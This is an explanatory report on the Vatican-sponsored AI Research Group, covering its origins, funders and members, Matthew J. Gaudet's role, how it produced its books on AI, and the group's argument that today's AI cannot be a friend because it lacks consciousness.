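# Matthew J. Gaudet and the AI Research Group of the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture

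## Why did the Vatican convene an AI research group, and what was it asked to do?

The AI Research Group brings together scholars from North America, mostly theologians and philosophers, who began studying artificial intelligence in 2020 at the invitation of the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture. It has produced two books. The first, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, by Gaudet, Herzfeld and colleagues, was published online in December 2023 and in print in 2024. It is about what AI means for human relationships and for the Christian idea of a person. Matthew J. Gaudet of Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in Silicon Valley, was one of the four lead authors, who coordinated and edited the book. The second, *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Scherz and Green, was published in December 2025 and is about whether people will keep making their own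 choices as software makes more of them.

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, works through departments called dicasteries. The Pontifical Council for Culture set up the research group's sponsor, the Centre for Digital Culture, to promote dialogue between the worlds of faith and technology. The Council has since been absorbed into the Dicastery for Culture and Education, which now oversees the Centre under Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça.

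Two officials matter for the group's history. Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop, earned a law degree before studying moral theology and ran communications for the diocese of Dublin. He moved to the Vatican in 2007, where he helped set up the pope's Twitter account. He joined the Council for Culture in 2015 and has been secretary of the Dicastery, its second in command, since 2022. Regina Munch, who interviewed him for the Catholic magazine *Commonweal*, calls him the founder of the Centre. The Centre's director, Angel González-Ferrer, came from the telecommunications company Telefónica. According to his Berkley Center profile, he led product marketing and business development for data connectivity there.

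### From a plenary assembly to a group of scholars

Published accounts date the group's origin to 2017, about 2018 or March 2020. The dates differ mostly because they refer to different events: the Council's interest in AI, a request from Pope Francis to Tighe, and the first meeting of the scholars.

The Vatican's contact with the technology industry is older than any of these. According to The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican's Work*, a group of Silicon Valley executives, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, approached the French priest Éric Salobir at a conference in 2016 and asked how they could reach the Vatican. This led to the Minerva Dialogues, annual closed meetings that began in a Dominican library in Rome. Tighe attended from the start. He described the meetings in *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview published in 2022 by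 Brian Patrick Green, director of technology ethics at Santa Clara's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. Tighe said the Silicon Valley side chose articles that people without technical training could follow, and everyone discussed them. The Vatican side found useful ideas in Thomas Aquinas, he said, but had to put them into terms the engineers could understand.

The Council for Culture formally took up AI at its plenary assembly of 15 to 18 November 2017. The Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the Plenary of the Pontifical Council for Culture* (2017) gives the theme as "The future of humanity: new challenges to anthropology". Anthropology here means the theological and philosophical account of what a human being is, not the social science. AI was one topic among several, and *New scenarios*, a report by the Catholic news agency AgenSIR, also lists panels on medicine and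 genetics and on neuroscience. But González-Ferrer's acknowledgements in the first book date the project to this assembly, and Tighe told Green that the Council's formal work on AI began there. The first result was a public conference on the common good in the digital age, which the Council held in September 2019 with another department, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. No source describes the assembly as having recruited a research group.

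According to Tamara Straus's account for Santa Clara University, *What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI?* (2026), Pope Francis asked Tighe around 2018 to help "map the terrain" of AI. This meant finding out who was developing and researching the technology and where anyone was thinking hard about its ethics. Tighe visited American Catholic universities, including Notre Dame and Santa Clara, and the group grew out of those visits. Tighe gave The Irish Times a less specific account of the conversation. He recalled that business people had told the pope the Church needed to think about AI more deliberately, and that Francis told him to develop the contacts and keep in touch.

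Both of those versions date from 2026, some eight years after the event. The 2021 conversation with Green is closer in time and supports the outline: ethically minded European business leaders approached Francis, who knew that the Council was interested and asked Tighe to follow up, which led to the Centre for Digital Culture. According to the same conversation, Tighe and Green first met in April 2019 on the Santa Clara campus, at a seminar on AI that Georgetown University had organised for Chinese and Western scholars. So the journeys did take place, but it is harder to say whether Francis asked for anything as definite as a map.

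Naoise Grenham, a policy analyst for the Catholic bishops of England and Wales, dates the group's formation to March 2020 in a review for the British think tank CEME, *'Encountering Artificial Intelligence' edited by Gaudet et al*. The student newspaper article *A theology of machines* (2024), in the Hillsdale Collegian, says only that Tighe formed it in 2020. According to Tighe's foreword to the first book, the scholars were due to hold their first meeting in March 2020, but the pandemic forced them online. The Centre must therefore have chosen most of the members earlier, probably in late 2019 or the first weeks of 2020. This fits Tighe's remark to Green in December 2021 that the academic groups had been at work for "about two years".

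### What the Centre wanted from the scholars

In the foreword, Tighe traces the invitation to a difficulty in the Centre's own conversations. The participants came from different sciences, religions, philosophical traditions and political camps, and Tighe compares the result to the "two cultures" of C. P. Snow, the English novelist and scientist who complained that scientists and literary intellectuals could no longer talk to each other. Yet the discussions often ended with the same questions: what separates people from machines, how to ensure that technology brings real human progress, and which values and practices help people and societies flourish. Tighe thought the Catholic tradition had a great deal to offer on these questions, and the Centre wanted theologians and philosophers who already studied digital technology to ensure that the tradition was fully represented.

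The interview with Green shows that the group was also meant to educate the Vatican itself. Tighe says that as the Minerva Dialogues went on, it became clear that they needed to draw on far wider Church sources than the officials in the room. Catholic universities were a "privileged reservoir" of knowledge, and the Council could act as a hub for them. In time, the scholars would help the Vatican think about AI in a more sophisticated way. This seems a sensible division of labour, since Tighe describes himself in the same conversation as a problem-solver and not a very speculative thinker, and he most wanted help with speculative problems.

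He separated those from the issues on which the Church already had something to say. Catholic social teaching, which covers society, work, the economy and the common good, dates in its modern form from Pope Leo XIII's 1891 letter on industrial labour, and Tighe expected it to extend fairly easily to automation, bias and inequality. He was more interested in the way AI forces people to ask again what makes them human. He worried, for example, that talk of intelligence as the mark of humanity, or of uploading a mind to a computer, implies that the body merely carries the real person, a view Christian teaching rejects. He also wanted ethicists to stop acting as outside experts with ready-made solutions and to help decision-makers reason about their decisions.

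This brief was broad and, by the members' own account, vague. Jordan Wales, a theologian at Hillsdale College and another of the first book's lead authors, told the Hillsdale Collegian that the group had no particular direction in its first year. He compared it to a kitchen where cooks from different traditions lay out their ingredients and wonder how to make a meal of them. The foreword mentions no set list of questions or planned book at the outset, and the members agreed to write a joint position paper only in September 2022.

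Other Vatican bodies were already working on AI. The foreword names the Pontifical Academy for Life, which sponsored the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 initiative with Microsoft and IBM; the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, which convened scientific experts; and two dicasteries that addressed AI's effects on peace, labour and public debate. Tighe told Green that little connected these efforts and that the Vatican "is not the most coordinated administrative unit". He hoped that the Secretariat of State, its central policy office, would bring them together. Formal coordination came only in 2026, through a new commission rather than the Secretariat of State. *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time*, from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, reports that this dicastery will run the commission in its first year and that the Dicastery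 for Culture and Education is among the members.

### How much authority the books carry

The group's books are not Church doctrine. Magisterial teaching is issued with the authority of the pope or the bishops, as with *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical that Pope Leo XIV published in May 2026. A Vatican department can also publish an official text in its own name, as the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education did jointly with *Antiqua et Nova* (2025). The AI Research Group has neither kind of authority. Both its books describe the members as scholars who came together at the Centre's invitation and under the auspices of the Dicastery for Culture and Education. In his preface to the second book, Tighe uses a slightly stronger word, writing that the Centre "established" the group, but founding a group of academics does not give them power to teach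 in the Church's name.

Tighe prefers to compare the first book to an *instrumentum laboris*, Latin for a working document. The Church uses the term for texts that are expected to start a discussion but not to settle it, most familiarly the papers bishops debate at a synod. In the conversation with Munch, Tighe described the book as an invitation to others to join the discussion, and warned against leaving the ethics of AI to experts, lawyers and politicians.

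Readers can easily take the book for more than that. Grenham explains the *instrumentum laboris* comparison correctly, but also says the book communicates "a general Catholic consensus" and credits it to the Dicastery in the publication details. The consensus for which Tighe thanks the members was among twenty academics from one continent, and does not show that the Church agreed.

The title page adds to the confusion by listing the group, the Centre, the Dicastery and the Holy See one under another, and so does the 2024 copyright line, which names the Dicastery. In the 2025 volume, the copyright belongs to Paul Scherz and Brian Patrick Green, its two lead authors. This change shows only who owns the rights to each text, not whether the Vatican reduced its involvement. Neither book explains the change, and Tighe introduced both.

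### Who paid

Three Spanish foundations, Fundación Telefónica, Fundación "LaCaixa" and Fundación ProFuturo, supported the Centre's work during the preparation of both books. The acknowledgements also thank two donors, Dan and Charmaine Warmenhoven, for making the project possible. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics supplied resources, infrastructure and organising staff for the first book and continued its support for the second. It also published a handbook with the Vatican office in July 2023 to help technology companies put ethics into practice, according to the Markkula Center's *How Should Faith Encounter AI?*

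Notre Dame also supported the later book. Scherz and Green acknowledge a university conference grant for the group's meeting there in July 2025, and money for editing and publication from the Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab. Some of the support therefore came from bodies with technology companies in their names. The acknowledgements list no amounts and mention no role for the funders in the content, so they give no evidence that the money shaped the argument, though they don't rule it out.

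### North America as a "first step"

The Centre wanted to draw on scholars from around the world. In his foreword, Tighe calls the North American group, which Santa Clara helped to identify, a "first step". He promises that the second will be an international gathering of scholars, with a global perspective and from other disciplines, that would use *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* as its starting point. In 2021 he had already talked to Green about reaching people in Asia and Latin America.

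No public record of that gathering has come to light. In his October 2025 preface to the second book, Tighe repeats the hope that the group's work will lead to wider dialogue, but he does not mention an international meeting, past or planned, and the members he introduces are still North American. The first book has reached Brazil, where a Catholic university press in Curitiba published a Portuguese translation, *Encontro com a inteligência artificial* (2025), by Gaudet, Herzfeld and colleagues.

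The closest match to the promised event is a symposium on Chinese and Western views of AI, held at Villa Malta in Rome on 16 and 17 April 2026. The Centre was a partner, Tighe gave the opening keynote conversation and González-Ferrer sat on two panels. Speakers came from Asia, Europe and the United States, according to the Berkley Center's *Georgetown Symposium Explores Chinese and Western Perspectives on AI*. But Georgetown University hosted the symposium as part of its programme on China and AI. The schedule in Georgetown University's *The Human Impact of the AI Revolution* (2026) does not list any lead author of either book, or *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* as a text for discussion.

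## Who belongs to the group, and what was Gaudet's part?

Twenty scholars wrote *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, four as lead authors and sixteen as contributing authors. All had their main post in the United States except Cory Andrew Labrecque, who teaches at Université Laval in Quebec City. Eight of the twenty worked in the San Francisco Bay Area, four at the Dominican School of Philosophy and Theology in Berkeley and four at Santa Clara University, including its Jesuit School of Theology. Santa Clara had helped the Centre find the members, which probably explains why so many worked in the area.

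The table below lists the contributing authors and their posts at the time, as Gaudet and colleagues give them. The last column shows their place in the group in 2025, according to Scherz and Green. By then, the group included an education section as well as the people who wrote its second book. OP marks a member of the Dominican order and SJ a Jesuit.

| Contributing author | Field and post at the time of the first book | Place in 2025 |
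|---|---|---|
| Nathan Colaner | AI and business ethics, Seattle University | contributing author |
| Jeremiah Coogan | New Testament, Jesuit School of Theology | contributing author |
| Mariele Courtois | moral theology, Benedictine College | contributing author |
| Brian Cutter | philosophy of mind, University of Notre Dame | not listed |
| David E. DeCosse | Catholic social ethics, Santa Clara University | not listed |
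| Justin Charles Gable, OP | philosophy, Dominican School | not listed |
| Brian Patrick Green | technology ethics, Santa Clara University | lead author |
| James Kintz | philosophy of mind, Dominican School | not listed |
| Cory Andrew Labrecque | bioethics, Université Laval | contributing author |
| Catherine Moon | moral theology, University of Virginia | education section |
| Anselm Ramelow, OP | philosophy, Dominican School | contributing author |
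| John P. Slattery | theology, science and technology ethics, Duquesne University | education section |
| Margarita Vega | philosophy, Dominican School | contributing author |
| Luis G. Vera | moral theology and media, Mount St. Mary's University | education section |
| Andrea Vicini, SJ | bioethics, Boston College | contributing author |
| Warren von Eschenbach | moral philosophy, University of North Texas System | education section |

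At least six of the twenty are philosophers, and several of those work on the mind or on what makes something a person. Most of the others are theologians who teach ethics, often medical ethics. One of them, Vicini, is also a paediatrician. Coogan is a New Testament scholar whose first book was about how early Christians used the new textual technologies of their time to read scripture and organise knowledge. Colaner advises businesses, governments and the military on AI. Von Eschenbach was the first managing director of Notre Dame's technology ethics centre before he moved to Texas.

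Fewer members had a background in computing. Herzfeld and Slattery hold degrees in computer science, and Wales has a master's in cognitive science and natural language. Only Herzfeld taught the subject, and none of the twenty lists a post at an AI company. This seems reasonable for a group that mainly asked what a human being is, but it leaves the group less equipped to judge what the technology can or will do.

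Levi Checketts, Marius Dorobantu, Mark McKenna, Veronica Martinez and Ann Skeet also joined the early discussions but did not become authors. The acknowledgements include thanks to all five but no explanation of why they stopped. Skeet was in the education section by 2025, so at least one of them did not leave for good.

### Herzfeld, Scherz and Wales

Noreen Herzfeld had written about AI for two decades. She studied mathematics and computer science at Pennsylvania State University, then earned a doctorate in theology at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley. Her book *In Our Image*, on AI and the human spirit, came out in 2002, and *The Artifice of Intelligence*, on divine and human relationships in an age of robots, in 2023. When the group wrote its first book, she held a chair in science and religion at the College of St. Benedict and St. John's University, where she taught computer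 science and theology. By 2025 she had become director for Benedictine spirituality and the environment at St. John's School of Theology and Seminary. She also holds a research post in Koper, Slovenia.

Paul Scherz trained in genetics as well as moral theology. His *Tomorrow's Troubles* (2022) is about what happens to ethics, particularly the virtue of prudence, when institutions rely on calculations of risk. He was an associate professor of religious studies at the University of Virginia when the group's first book appeared, and now holds a chair in theology at Notre Dame. Scherz, one of the two lead authors of the group's second book, is also a programme chair at the Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab, which helped to fund it.

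Jordan Joseph Wales held a chair in theology at Hillsdale College, where he worked on early Christian ideas about the vision of God and on AI. He studied theology at Oxford and cognitive science at Edinburgh before his doctorate at Notre Dame, and was writing his own book on theology and AI. He also made the first book's cover. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, he asked the image generator Dall-E for a sibyl conjuring a deep neural network, in the style of Raphael.

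### How Gaudet came to AI

In his curriculum vitae, Gaudet (2023) lists a degree in mechanical engineering from Villanova University and five years as an officer in the US Navy's Civil Engineer Corps, including a posting on a ship based in Japan. He then took a master's in theology, taught high school, and finished a doctorate in 2015 at the Graduate Theological Union, where Herzfeld had also studied. His dissertation was on the ethics of military combat. After some years of adjunct teaching, mainly at the University of San Francisco, he joined Santa Clara's School of Engineering in 2018 as a lecturer in engineering ethics. Since 2022 he has directed its ethics programmes, which teach future engineers the basics of moral philosophy and theology.

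Most of his earlier publications are about just war, cognitive disability and universities, especially the treatment of teachers on insecure contracts, rather than AI. His first listed work on AI is a 2020 talk on what makes a good technologist. In 2021 he wrote an essay on what AI ethics could learn from bioethics, and gave a paper in Ljubljana on whether lethal autonomous weapons fit the just war tradition, a question close to his dissertation. By 2023 he was lecturing on such weapons and the "culture of encounter", Pope Francis's phrase for a way of living built on compassionate involvement with other people. The group had by then made the same phrase the theme of its book.

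### The 2022 special issue

His largest piece of work on AI before the book was *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a special issue of the Journal of Moral Theology that he edited with Green. He had already joined the journal's editorial board in 2018 and co-edited two issues on university life. He and Green began the AI issue more than three years before it was finished, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Gaudet and Green Co-Edit Special AI Issue*, published in May 2022. They had therefore started by spring 2019, about a year before the research group was due to meet for the first time, so the issue cannot have begun as the group's project.

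But the two projects soon shared most of their people. In his interview with Tighe for the issue, Green said that many contributors were taking part in the Vatican's academic dialogues. Eleven of the issue's fourteen contributors also co-wrote *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*. Of the other three, Checketts took part in the early discussions and Mark Graves attended some of the group's sessions as a guest expert. Roberto Dell'Oro, who wrote on whether a robot can be a person, has no known link to the group.

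Gaudet opened the issue with *An Introduction to the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a twelve-page primer on the moral questions and on terms such as machine learning, neural networks and superintelligence. The next article, *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Theology* (2022), by Green, Gaudet and colleagues, is a conversation among eleven scholars about what AI means for theology, human self-understanding and society. All four of the later lead authors took part, and Green considered it perhaps the most important article in the issue.

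The single-author articles were more specialised. Vicini examined facial recognition and the use of AI in the justice system and at work. Herzfeld argued that autonomous weapons might remove human emotion from the battlefield, but would make war too easy and let people escape moral responsibility for it. Checketts objected that AI is an attempt to recreate a model of intelligence far removed from the lives of the poor. Slattery wrote on racism and bias in technology. Wales wrote that the use of AI either reveals the world or hides it behind narrow purposes.

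The Markkula Center asked the editors about the AI-generated pictures they had used to illustrate the issue. Green was content to call them human art because people had made the algorithm. Gaudet was less sure whether the artist was the programmer who built the tool or he and Green, who had chosen the settings. He also said that much of his vocation was to make ethics digestible for "the ethical layperson", someone without a doctorate in philosophy or theology.

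### What Gaudet did in the group

Gaudet describes himself as a member of the research group from 2020 to 2022 and as "Lead Author" from 2022, the year the members agreed to write together. In the first book's acknowledgements, González-Ferrer thanks Gaudet, Herzfeld, Scherz and Wales for coordinating and guiding the working groups that shaped the text.

Gaudet is also a series editor of Theological Investigations of Artificial Intelligence, in which both books appeared. The group publishes the series with the Journal of Moral Theology. The volumes are free to download from the journal's website, and Wipf and Stock sells them in print. The other series editors are Jason King of St. Mary's University in San Antonio and M. Therese Lysaught of Loyola University Chicago. Neither helped write either book, so Gaudet is the only series editor who also belongs to the group. Given his years on the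 journal's board, he may well have helped bring the group and the journal together, though no source credits him with this.

No source calls Gaudet the group's director, chair or leader. Each book names lead authors for that volume but no officers of the group. "Lead Author" refers to his part in the first book, though it can look like a rank beside the group's name in a curriculum vitae. His name comes first in citations because the four editors are listed alphabetically.

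It is also impossible to tell which parts of the first book he wrote. The table of contents names no chapter authors, and Santa Clara's library record lists people only as lead or contributing authors. His earlier work doesn't settle the question. The book discusses two subjects he had worked on, autonomous weapons and casuistry (the method of reasoning from settled moral cases to new ones, which he studied for his doctorate), but Herzfeld had also published on autonomous weapons, and the members wrote in teams. It is safest to attribute the book's views to all its authors, as Prusak does in his 2024 review for the National Catholic Reporter, *Vatican research group's book outlines AI's 'brave new world'*.

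Gaudet seems to have left most of the public discussion of the group's work to others. Munch interviewed Herzfeld and Slattery alongside Tighe about the first book, Wales talked to his college's student newspaper, and Green spoke to Straus about the second book. Even the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, at Gaudet's own university, did not mention him when it announced the first book. It singled out DeCosse and Green, who worked at the Center, as members of the group. Gaudet's comments on the special issue come closest to a public statement about the group's work, but they do not mention the group.

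### The group in 2025

Thirteen people wrote *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, with Scherz and Green as lead authors. Gaudet and Herzfeld, previously lead authors, were contributing authors this time. Gaudet still held the same post at Santa Clara and had since co-written *Eight Theories of Justice* (2025), a book on philosophical and theological ethics.

Two of the thirteen were new. Heather Foucault-Camm, a former science teacher with degrees in chemical physics, runs a programme on science and religion at Notre Dame and is studying there for a doctorate in moral theology. Joseph Vukov is a philosopher at Loyola University Chicago and the author of *Staying Human in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

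Nine people who wrote for the first book did not write for the second, but four of them were still in the group. Scherz and Green thank the group's education section for comments on the manuscript and name nine members: Moon, Vera, Slattery, von Eschenbach, Skeet, Jason Heron, Kevin Gary, Maria Morrow and Taylor Nutter. Adding the thirteen people who wrote the second book gives at least twenty-two people in the group, slightly more than had written the first book.

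The other five are Cutter, DeCosse, Gable, Kintz and Wales. It is unclear from the second book whether they had left the group or only sat out this volume. The question matters most for Wales, the only lead author of the first book who did not write for the second. Gaudet was still a member in 2026. He moderated a discussion of Pope Leo's encyclical on AI at Santa Clara University, with Green on the panel, and the university's *Are We Building Babel or Jerusalem?* introduces him as a member of the group.

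## How did twenty scholars write one book?

According to Tighe's foreword to Gaudet and colleagues, the members talked for more than two years before they decided to write anything together. When the pandemic forced them online in 2020, they formed three working groups, which met monthly until September 2022.

Wales described three groups to the Hillsdale Collegian in 2024. One asked how dealing with AI forms a person's moral character. Another studied what "seemingly personal" technologies do to human relationships. His own group worked on machine consciousness, and wanted a position that made sense of the existing literature and that people already in the debate could follow. He called much of this "intellectual translation", because the theologians had to put their ideas into terms programmers would understand. Wales gave no dates, but these are probably the groups in Tighe's foreword.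 At least two of them match chapters in the book, one on consciousness and one called "Encounters with Seemingly Personal AI".

The groups also invited experts to particular discussions. The acknowledgements name the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, Mark Graves, and Julie Gregoire and Natalie Mayerhofer from the University of Montreal's hospital centre. Ahmed Amer of Santa Clara University helped with the history of computing in the introduction. Joshua Peck and Annemarie Arnold took notes at the meetings. Their notes were probably useful later, because some early participants left before the end and others joined late. Mariele Courtois, for example, started work on the project only in spring 2022 (Hoopes, 2024, *Vatican research group publishes AI book for developers and users*).

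### From position paper to book

The whole group first met in person at Santa Clara in September 2022. The members agreed there to write a position paper bringing together the work of the previous two years. They chose its central themes and set up several writing and editorial teams. Tighe does not say how many teams there were or who served on them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, so the members did most of their writing just as the public began to argue about the subject. They met again in Rome in June 2023 and largely finished the text there, nine months after they had agreed to start. (The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics published a photograph of the group at the Vatican with the date 2022. This doesn't fit Tighe's calendar, and the picture may well come from the 2023 meeting.)

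By then the position paper had become an eight-chapter book. Tighe dated his foreword October 2023, and the Journal of Moral Theology posted the book online on 14 December. Pickwick Publications, an imprint of Wipf and Stock, was due to publish the 274-page print edition in March 2024, according to Prusak.

### Who counts as the author

In an ordinary edited collection, each scholar signs a chapter and is responsible for it. The editors choose the contributors and write an introduction, and the chapters can contradict each other. Gaudet and Green's 2022 special issue mostly worked this way, so readers know that Herzfeld made its case against autonomous weapons.

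*Encountering Artificial Intelligence* has no signed chapters. The title page lists the AI Research Group as the author and the four lead authors as editors, and the introduction uses "we" throughout. This probably follows from the decision at Santa Clara to write a position paper, which required a shared position rather than twenty signed essays.

Libraries and publishers have had to fit this arrangement into their usual categories. The journal's page for the book gives only the group as author. Santa Clara's library recommends a citation that starts with the group and then names all twenty people, the four lead authors first. Texas A&M University's catalogue lists the group and the Centre for Digital Culture as corporate authors and the four lead authors as editors, and places the Centre under the heading "Catholic Church".

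### How "encounter" became the theme

The book's main theme, "encounter", shows how the group got from separate conversations to a common text. Members remember it as a side note in their early discussions that only later became a recurring theme. The idea comes from Pope Francis's "culture of encounter". For him, it was not enough to see someone suffer and say "What a shame".

Herzfeld told Munch that the group built the book around the idea of encounter because it applied to both halves. In the first half, the authors asked what a real encounter requires. They decided that it requires consciousness, so they spent a long time on what consciousness is and whether a machine could have it. In the second half, their ethical concerns centred on encounter. Herzfeld's own test for technology in the interview is whether it puts distance between people.

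Slattery gave Munch another reason for using the idea of encounter. Francis also wrote about the technocratic paradigm, his phrase for treating the world and its people as material to be controlled by technique. A book built on that phrase alone might have done little except condemn technology, and Slattery pointed out that people live with technology all the time and use it to talk across continents. With encounter, the scholars could also recommend something. Slattery extended the idea to animals, plants and the rest of the natural world, so it covered environmental questions too.

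The book uses the word "encounter" rather broadly. In the introduction, an authentic encounter between persons means compassion on both sides, which the authors think today's AI cannot offer. Yet they also write of an encounter with "something as ingenious and confounding as AI", and the title depends on this looser sense. The theme is also more visible in the first half of the book, where two of the four chapters have "encounter" in their titles, compared with none of the three in the second half.

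### A book with two starting points

Part I of the book is about what persons, intelligence and consciousness are, and Part II is about the harm and good that AI is already doing. Gaudet and colleagues say that the order has no logical significance and that a printed book simply has to put one part first. Readers worried about sentient machines can start with Part I, and those worried about present dangers can start with Part II. Each part is a little over a hundred pages long.

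This was a practical arrangement for a group with two sets of interests. Some members had spent two years on machine consciousness, while others cared more about work, war or medicine. The group did not have to decide whether one must know what a person is before judging a hiring algorithm, and the book includes arguments for starting with either part. But a reader who starts with Part II meets the ethical advice before the account of the person that is meant to support it.

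The introduction contains slips of the kind one would expect when several teams write drafts and editors combine them, though single authors make them too. Its list of the fields covered in chapter 7 includes the environment twice. It calls the first part "Anthropological Explorations", while the contents page has "Anthropological Investigations". It also repeats, in nearly the same words, the hope that the authors' Christian reflection will "join with an existing conversation".

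### What consensus gained and what it hid

The main benefit of writing together was breadth. Chapter 7 alone covers subjects from the family and schools to healthcare, politics and the military, and no one member could have written all of it with authority. The common voice also made it easier for Tighe to present the book as a starting point for discussion, since others could respond to one text instead of twenty.

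The drawback is that nobody outside the group can tell who holds which view, or how firmly. In his review, for example, Prusak found it strange that the authors allow that God could make a machine conscious, and he thought this pointed to a deeper confusion about what consciousness is. If one philosopher had signed the chapter, Prusak could have put the objection to that person. As it is, the passage could be a conviction all twenty shared, one team's opinion that the others let stand, or a compromise. Brian Cutter and James Kintz both work on the philosophy of mind, and their names are on the book, but this doesn't show that either would defend every step of the argument.

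No known public account describes a dispute within the group. Wales's comparison to cooks with different ingredients refers to different interests and traditions rather than quarrels. Tighe thanks the members for "finding consensus", which suggests that they did not start with one, but he does not say what they had disagreed about. The table of contents lists no dissenting statement. Twenty academics are unlikely to have agreed about consciousness from the start, so they probably settled their differences in the meetings or wrote the book in a way that avoided them.

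### How the second book was made

The themes of the group's first book came out of two years of open discussion. For the second, *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the members began by choosing a narrower subject, human agency (people's capacity to make and act on their own choices). Green told Straus in April 2026 that they had started two years earlier, when almost nobody was discussing the risks AI poses to agency.

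The authors again met online and invited guests. The acknowledgements in Scherz and Green name the writer Matthew Crawford, the psychologist Yvonne Masakowski, the neuroscientist Brett Kagan and the neurosurgeon Jordan Amadio. Joshua Peck, who had taken notes for the first book, returned as one of three research assistants.

For the first book, the members held their plenary meeting at Santa Clara in 2022, before they wrote. By the time they met at Notre Dame in July 2025, they had a manuscript to criticise, and they settled its final structure there. Four people from outside the group gave extensive comments: the computer scientist Walter Scheirer, the engineer Megan Levis Scheirer, the historian of science Thomas Stapleford and the Spanish theologian Javier Prades. The first book's acknowledgements list guest experts and the journal's editors, but no outside readers of a draft. Adding them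 looks like an improvement, because a group that writes by consensus can easily stop noticing its own assumptions. But the Scheirers and Stapleford worked at Notre Dame, as did Scherz, so they were not especially distant critics.

Tighe dated his preface 3 October 2025, less than three months after the meeting. The finished book has twelve chapters in three parts, on what agency is, how AI can weaken it and how people might strengthen it. This order is more conventional than the first book's two starting points, and it suits a book about one question. As with the first book, the title page lists the group as author and the two lead authors as editors, and the contents page gives no names beside the chapters.

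### The education section and the third volume

The group's education section also commented on the manuscript at Notre Dame and later produced its own book. Chapter 7 of the first book had already covered schools, and chapter 8 had included recommendations for educators. Slattery, who later belonged to the section, had told Munch that handing education over to generative AI seems easy but takes away people's own responsibility for it.

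The Journal of Moral Theology posted the new book on 9 November 2026 as the third volume in the series. *New Journal Issues, Call for Essays, and How to Support the JMT* (Rovati, 2026) lists Catherine Moon, Taylor Nutter and Luis Vera as the book's editors. All three came from the education section, and none had been a lead author of the earlier volumes. The journal again credits the research group alongside the editors.

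The book is about educational technology that runs on AI. *Educating in the Age of AI* (Vera, 2026) starts from the claim that technology is never neutral, because tools encourage some actions and discourage others. Its example is the car, which can make people more individualistic and less attached to a place, though with the right habits they can use it for good ends. The authors then combine this view of technology with Catholic ideas about education and the human person.

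In his review for CEME, Grenham called the first book the first of three volumes. The series now has three volumes, and the group is working on two more books, one about the culture of Silicon Valley and another about AI's effect on labour. Jason Heron, a member of the education section who teaches at a Benedictine university in South Dakota, described these plans in mid-2026, according to Mount Marty University's *Heron Continues Vatican-Supported Artificial Intelligence Research*.

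## What did the group conclude, and how well does it stand up?

Gaudet and colleagues concluded that today's AI systems cannot be anyone's friend or partner, because they have no inner life to share. The case takes up chapters 2 to 4 of *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* and runs roughly as follows:

1. A personal relationship is a mutual sharing of experience.
2. Only a conscious being has experience to share.
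3. Neither acting like a conscious being nor processing information like one amounts to being conscious.
4. AI systems are not conscious.
5. So AI systems cannot be friends or romantic partners, however well they imitate them.

The group mostly explains what a relationship is and why behaviour is a bad test of consciousness. It gives much less support for its claim that AI systems lack consciousness, which is the weakest step in its argument.

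### Why a relationship needs consciousness

The group's account of relationships starts with the history of the word "person". In Rome a *persona* was an actor's mask, and later a social role, so someone with no useful role in the city hardly counted as a person. Early Christians gave the word a new meaning to explain how the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit could be one God. Theologians came to hold that these three persons of the Trinity exist by giving themselves to one another. Human beings, made in God's image, therefore live most fully when they give themselves to others and receive others in return. The group quotes Gregory the Great, a sixth-century pope, for whom compassion meant taking a suffering neighbour's state of mind into oneself before doing anything to help, so a being with no states of mind cannot be compassionate in this sense.

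The group takes its definition of consciousness from the philosopher John Searle, who defines it as the states of awareness that begin when we wake from a dreamless sleep and last until we are unconscious again. There is something it feels like to be in these states. This is a low standard, which a dog meets, and the group treats consciousness in this sense as necessary but not sufficient for a relationship.

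They think understanding requires consciousness too. Medieval thinkers distinguished *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning, from *intellectus*, the direct grasp of what a thing is. A theory that equates thought with computation leaves, at best, "the ghost of *ratio* without *intellectus*".

An argument like this could have ugly consequences for people who are unconscious or severely disabled, a problem the authors address in several footnotes. They define a person as any member of the kind of being that is ordinarily capable of experience and compassion, so injury, immaturity and disability exclude no human being. This definition includes someone in a persistent vegetative state but excludes a carrot. It protects the people it should, but it also means that consciousness decides whether two beings can share a relationship at a given time, and not, by itself, who is a person.

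### Behaviour, information and the missing proof

The philosopher John Danaher argues that we call people our friends because they consistently behave as friends do, and that we could call a robot a friend if it behaved the same way. The group replies that a planetarium visitor who doesn't know she is looking at a screen may reasonably believe she sees the night sky, but she is still wrong. In the same way, a robot could give us all the usual evidence of friendship without being a friend.

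Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, went further and treated talk of beliefs and desires as a way of predicting behaviour. The group replies that a woman who says her husband loves her cares what he thinks of her, not only how he treats her. This is convincing as an account of what she means.

The group's answer to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad is less convincing, because it gives a reason to hope he is wrong without showing that he is. Harnad accepts that consciousness is real but thinks physical causes alone produce our actions, so that feelings accompany what we do without affecting it. The group objects that, if this were true, nobody would ever truly give themselves to anyone.

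The group also rejects theories that identify consciousness with some function, such as making information available throughout a system. It says these theories explain the function but leave out the experience. Many philosophers agree, but a functionalist would answer that the group has assumed the gap between function and experience that it needs to prove. The group also points to dogs and guinea pigs, whose consciousness current science cannot explain, as a sign that purely physical descriptions are incomplete. Most physicalists would readily admit that today's science is incomplete and expect later science to do better.

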